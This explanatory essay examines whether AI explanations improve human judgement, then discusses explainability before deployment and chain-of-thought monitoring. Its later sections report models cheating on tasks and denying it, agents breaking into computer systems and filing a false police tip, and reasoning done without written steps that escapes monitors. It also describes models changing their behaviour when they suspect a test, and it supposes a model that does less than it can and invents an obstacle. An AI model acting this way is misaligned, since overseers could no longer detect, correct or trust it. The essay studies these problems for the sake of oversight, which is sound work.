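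The students' accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after they saw its explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81. The explanations therefore made them more confident but no more accurate. They didn't reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong, though. In those cases it was 33.7 per cent both before and after the explanation.

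The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups. One group worked alone, and the other four each saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a probability for each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. A third experiment gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six. One group in this experiment read explanations written by human experts.

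| Task and support | Right advice followed | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT: expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

(The 57.0 per cent comes from putting the two rates beside it into the formula above.)

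On the puzzles, students given probabilities corrected the AI's errors in 30 of 80 cases, compared with 13 of 80 for students given written explanations. But the differences in correction rates across the four groups with AI support were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the form of support had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up in about one experiment in 18. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment doesn't settle whether the form of support matters.

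The groups also saw different puzzles, because the explanations came from Claude and the probabilities from a specialised network called DCNet, and the researchers needed six puzzles that the model in question got right and four that it got wrong. Perhaps the ones DCNet got wrong were easier for people than the ones Claude got wrong. To correct the AI, a student also had to find the right option among the remaining seven, and students working alone solved only 24.6 per cent of the puzzles. Some may have realised that the AI was wrong but picked another wrong answer.

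The first version of the paper made a stronger claim. Its title began "The Persuasion Paradox", and its abstract said that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). Cohen and colleagues dropped this title in August 2026, and the revised paper concludes that no single form of support works best everywhere.

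The first experiment supports the original claim about confidence, at least for these puzzles. The claim about reliance has weaker support, because the groups in the puzzle study did not differ significantly in how often they followed right advice. The LSAT results count against any general conclusion that explanations impair judgement. Students who read ChatGPT's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only LSAT group to score above the AI's 60 per cent, although they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

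The revised conclusion fits these results better, but the experiments can't show why the two tasks had different outcomes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, while a reader has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. The prompts also differed. Claude had to explain the logic behind its answer, whereas ChatGPT had to comment on all four options, which may have helped students notice a better one.

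### Longer explanations and greater confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The score was how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

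The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For some questions, participants saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and for others they also read a short or long justification. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 9, 34 and 115 words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the sentence alone.

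Wording that reflected the model's internal probability helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers estimated this afterwards by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match that probability. But the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge the questions required, so recognizing a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one.

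*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of 1,626 users, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. The explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more than showing the AI's confidence did.

Several later studies agree. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when they read the neutral explanations, but their accuracy did not change significantly. GPT-4o was right about 70 per cent of the time, so accuracy should have improved a little if people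 had become equally more likely to accept right and wrong predictions. An exploratory analysis found that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people distrusted it.

Professional training may not protect people from this effect. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,855 diagnoses by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found that explanations also increased reliance on AI among 228 people screening proposals for new products and services.

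The effect isn't universal. In Sun's experiment with about 200 people, explanations changed neither participants' confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Experience with AI may also matter. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at people whose first answer was wrong when the AI's was right. After reading a written explanation, those with no experience of AI switched to its answer 76.7 per cent of the time, and those with experience 51.1 per cent. Across all types of explanation, the experienced group was also less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one (32.3 against 40.2 per cent). They seem to have been harder to persuade whether the AI was right or wrong.

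### When an explanation makes checking easier

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five maze studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80 per cent accuracy. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

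In the largest mazes, people who saw a drawn path to the suggested exit accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the exit. In the small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the drawn path but did not reduce overreliance, presumably because they were tedious to follow through the maze. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

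Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch. As this account predicts, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

But a maze is close to an ideal case, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible error and anyone can recognise a wall. A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, where the error is a missing fact or a subtly false claim. Finding that error may take as much knowledge as making the diagnosis.

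Studies of other tasks offer some support. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviewed 29 earlier comparisons to see whether people given AI explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did better in all five cases where the explanation let them check the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had been enough to get that result. Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results were public, so the results may have influenced their judgments.

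### Persuasion and verification

A persuasive explanation makes readers more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it is right, while a verifiable explanation lets them check it. Fok and Weld illustrate the difference with two explanations that both highlight part of a text. In the first, an AI is asked where Einstein was born. It answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer. In the second, the AI is asked whether a film review is favourable. It wrongly answers yes and highlights a line praising the special effects. The review does contain that line, but it ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlight won't see that the answer is wrong.

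An explanation can also let readers verify one answer but not the opposite one. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, readers learn little about the other two from a valid path to one.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 supports them. Claude said it carried the 1, which it does not appear to have done, but a user who follows the steps can confirm that the answer is 95.

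An explanation can also be completely faithful without helping the reader check the answer. A bank could show a loan officer every weight in a large scoring formula, and the officer still couldn't tell whether an applicant's score was right. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a faithful explanation can be too technical to act on. Whether readers can check an explanation also depends on what they know. A radiologist can compare a description of a shadow on a scan with the scan itself, but a patient who can't read the scan can only decide whether to believe the description.

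A faithful explanation can still expose a bad reason. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and its explanation correctly shows that it relied on a mark outside the lung, a doctor has grounds to distrust the diagnosis. But this works only when the doctor can tell that the reason is bad. A model can also reach a wrong answer for a sensible reason, or a right answer for a silly one, and a doctor who judged the answers by their reasons would misjudge both.

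For some decisions, no explanation would let anyone verify the answer at the time. A lender can tell a refused applicant exactly which facts counted against her, which may help her use her legal right to contest the decision. But the lender can't show that she would have failed to repay, because that depends on future events.

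## Must a model be explainable before it is safe to deploy?

A company that releases an AI model can't check most of its answers in advance, because it doesn't know what people will ask or which jobs they will hand over. Some people think the company should therefore find out why the model behaves as it does before releasing it. The argument goes like this:

1. No set of tests can cover every situation that a widely used model will meet.
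2. To trust a model in situations nobody has tested, people must know why it acts as it does.
3. Nobody knows this about today's powerful models.
4. So companies should not deploy powerful models widely until somebody does.

A model can pass a large test and still fail often once deployed. If it completes 30,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious failure, an examiner can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, the model could still fail seriously up to about 10,000 times a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about 300 million tasks without a serious failure, and even that result would be a poor guide to kinds of request the sample left out.

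The claim that researchers don't fully understand how models reach their answers is also fair. They can partly trace how a small model adds two numbers, but not how a large model completes a day's worth of work. Most of the dispute is about whether people need to know why a model gave an answer before they can trust it.

### Two versions of the argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out much of this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers set the conditions for a model's training but don't design the mechanisms that result, so they can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. Testing is particularly weak at detecting deception. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. A model's own account of its reasons has the same weakness, since a deceptive model could make it up.

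Amodei thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would very probably reveal whether a model tended to lie or seek power, and he bet that researchers would have it within five to ten years. If both forecasts were right, a company that waited for the scan would hold back its most powerful models for at least three years.

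Amodei accepts something close to the premises, but he does not accept the ban or ask companies to wait. He opposed requiring such scans by law at that stage because it wasn't clear what the law should specify. Instead, he proposed that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He also proposed export controls on chips to give the research more time. He treats understanding as a matter of degree, and thinks each advance makes problems easier to find.

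Cullen O'Keefe and Winter are more concerned with accountability. They open with incidents from 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computer systems. In another incident, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. After such incidents, investigators need to establish what the agents did and why. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise counts understanding an incident afterwards as part of oversight.

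Their thesis, that advances in capability can't come at the expense of scrutability, sets a different condition from the four-step argument. Taken literally, it would let a company release a model that nobody understands well, as long as it was no harder to scrutinise than the model before it. It would also count against a more capable model that was harder to scrutinise, even if people still understood it fairly well.

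### What a monitor can learn from written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is currently the easiest evidence to read about why it acts. In a position paper, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere recommended using it for safety (Korbak et al., 2025). An automated monitor reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The company running the model can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely.

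If training rewards only a model's final answer, it doesn't directly discourage the model from writing incriminating things before that answer, such as an intention to cheat. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written "Let's hack", and others have explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write out reasoning that a monitor can check. First, a model can only work out so much without writing, and they think many of the most severe harms would take enough planning to reach that limit. Second, a model may write out its reasoning from habit even on easier tasks, and a monitor can then catch things it would otherwise miss. Habit is a weaker protection, though, and they warn that a monitor flagging nothing on these tasks isn't strong evidence of safety.

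A monitor can be useful even if the reasoning it reads omits most of what led to each decision, as it often omits planted hints. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs involve serious misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or about 100. A person who reviews the roughly 108 flagged runs will find most of the misbehaviour while reading about 1 per cent of the transcripts.

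The monitor could stop working without anyone noticing. If the model no longer needs to write down the relevant steps, the monitor might catch only 1 of the 10. It would then flag about 101 runs instead of 108, and the reviewers would see almost no difference. They need to know the catch rate, but they can't learn it from the monitor's reports.

### Measuring monitorability

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types for this.

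In an intervention evaluation, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning why its behaviour changed. This resembles the hint experiments, except that the score depends on what the monitor can work out.

A process evaluation uses a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Of the three, this comes closest to testing how a model reached its answer, but it depends on the experts' list being complete. Experts listing ways to add 36 and 59 would surely have included carrying the 1, but might well have missed the two parallel paths Claude used.

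An outcome-property evaluation starts with a property of the result that researchers can establish independently, such as whether a program passes its tests by exploiting a flaw in them. The monitor then has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

OpenAI plots the results using a score called G-mean², which multiplies two rates:

G-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of other cases cleared)

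A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 99 per cent of the others scores about 0.79. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the others.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final output. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, did not noticeably reduce monitorability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model takes more computation and gives up a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

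The results were much worse in one test of sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user. OpenAI also acknowledges that models may recognise that they are being tested, and that the results may not carry over to real misbehaviour.

The result most relevant to self-explanation came from asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. These questions helped the monitor, but less so when the monitor could read only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that models aren't forthcoming in what they tell the user and reveal more in their reasoning.

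Asking a model whether it cheated seems to be one of the weaker ways to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

### Forty minutes of mathematics without written steps

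The case for monitoring depends on models having to write out their reasoning, and they now need to do so less. AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without written working. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

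A model that can solve mathematics problems that take a person 40 minutes, without written reasoning, has more room to form a complicated plan silently than one limited to six-minute problems. But competition problems are a poor stand-in for planning a fraud, so we shouldn't assume that Astra can silently plan whatever a person could plan in 40 minutes. It is safer to conclude that models can now do much harder tasks without written reasoning, and that a monitor calibrated on older models may now miss more.

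Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity. The base model is what developers have after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

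perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens) )

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token tᵢ that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 1/8, the perplexity falls to 8.

A plausible reason for the connection is that a lot of text gives results without the working, as an answer key does. To predict such a result well, a model has to work it out internally.

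Korbak and colleagues worried a good deal about practices developers could avoid, such as rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, which may teach it to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it decides. They made no recommendation about showing the chain of thought to users, partly because complaints might push companies to train models this way. If better prediction also makes models harder to monitor, the problem is hard to avoid, because prediction is what pretraining is for and few developers would give it up. Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although they call their measures imperfect proxies.

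Some design changes have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. Such a model can do more steps in sequence before it has to write anything. draganover asks every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes with perplexity.

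Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. In March 2026 they still struggled to do this, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

Some properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning. But according to 凤凰网科技, it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

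Developers may be able to reverse some of it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. In symbols, with question x, reasoning r and output y, the quantity is roughly the average of

log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)

The value is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The training method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had first made harder to monitor. However, reasoning that contained only the answer would also predict it well, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the text explains anything. It is also not yet known whether the method works on a model that can do as much without written reasoning as Astra can.

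Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to publish their monitorability results and consider them when deciding what to release. OpenAI, at least, has published its results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, has a chapter of more than 25 pages on monitorability, including an outside evaluation by AISI. OpenAI released Astra even though it reported that the model's reasoning had become significantly less monitorable. By O'Keefe and Winter's standard, that decision is hard to defend, because the model became less scrutable as it became more capable.

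### What a behavioural test can miss

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites a behavioural test as a reason for trust. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 per cent of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did, which is good evidence about one kind of misconduct.

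Passing a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions is no evidence about other kinds of misbehavior. Suppose a model gave up on a task it could have finished and invented an obstacle to explain why the work was incomplete. It would pass the test, because it would have done less than it was permitted to do. A researcher who believed the explanation would then look for a problem that didn't exist.

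Both sides of the argument could cite a case like this. Nobody can list every behaviour worth testing for, so a developer could easily release the model without checking for this one. But testers could expose the behaviour without understanding its mechanism, by giving the model similar tasks for different stated purposes and comparing how much it finished. They could then test later models for it, though without knowing the cause they would have little basis for predicting where else a model might quietly do less than it could.

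### Trust based on a track record

One argument against requiring explainability is that people often have good reason to trust things they can't explain. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Trials show that both drugs work. London concluded that requiring systems to be explainable could harm patients if a less explainable system were more accurate.

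Medicine also has cases where doctors had a convincing explanation of why a treatment should work, and it took a trial to show that the treatment was harmful. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. A randomised trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

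Beisbart applies similar reasoning to AlphaFold 2, an AI system that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with experimental data indicate that a high proportion of these predictions are very accurate. Given this record, Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing the system's next prediction, or at least in treating it as an excellent approximation.

A model's track record can be strong grounds for trusting it, even if nobody knows why it gives the answers it does. Track records are most useful when the task stays the same and somebody can measure the results. A hospital that uses a model to look for one disease on one type of scan can compare the model's answers with later biopsies and calculate how often the model is wrong. The hospital can do this without any explanation from the model, and a fluent explanation would add little to a few thousand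 checked cases.

A model's record of accuracy is a less reliable guide once conditions change. A model that has learned to rely on a mark outside the lung may do well for years in a hospital where that mark goes with cancer, and then fail in the next one. With an accurate explanation, the second hospital could have foreseen the problem. London's view partly allows for this, since he wanted people to rely on opaque systems only for the particular tasks on which they had proved accurate. But developers sell general-purpose models for tasks nobody has specified, and an agent that works alone for days will meet situations that no trial included. Each new model also needs its own trials, much as a new drug does.

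Drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug, because a trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000. The equivalent for AI is monitoring models in use. Someone who trusts models on their record therefore has reason to worry about models becoming harder to monitor too, because without good monitoring the record may leave out important failures.

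### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Testers try to prevent this by making their tests realistic, much as drug researchers give some patients a placebo without revealing who got it, but this is getting harder. In a test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. That doesn't mean it behaved differently, but AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) says leading models increasingly adjust their behaviour when they recognise a test.

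Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary runs but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 90 per cent of test runs. The tests will then show a rate of

0.1 × 2% = 0.2%

which is a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind will only make the wrong figure more precise. This is the most serious weakness in the reliability reply, because it applies even when the test tasks are exactly the ones the model will do in use.

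Testers mainly need to know whether the model would have acted differently if it had thought the situation was real. Evidence about its reasons would help, even if that evidence is incomplete or doesn't come from the model's own account of itself. For example, tools that turn activations into text have already picked up signs that a model suspected it was being tested, though it never said so.

The experts AISI interviewed disagree about what can be done in the meantime. Some doubt that controlled scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour produce meaningful evidence, which affects how much those tests should count in a decision to release a model. The experts also disagree about whether it is enough to watch an agent's actions and block or undo the harmful ones. If it is, a company could safely deploy some models that it neither understands nor fully trusts, by limiting what they can do.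 That would work better for an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve than for one that sends payments that can't be reversed.

Interpretability tools will need a track record before anyone can rely on them to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. As in a trial of a medical test, the condition was known, so correct diagnoses could be counted. But a tool that always found planted flaws could still miss flaws that arise on their own in training. People who want to replace testing with understanding would first have to test the tool, and they would still have to ask, as they do when testing a model, whether the results hold for cases they hadn't tried.
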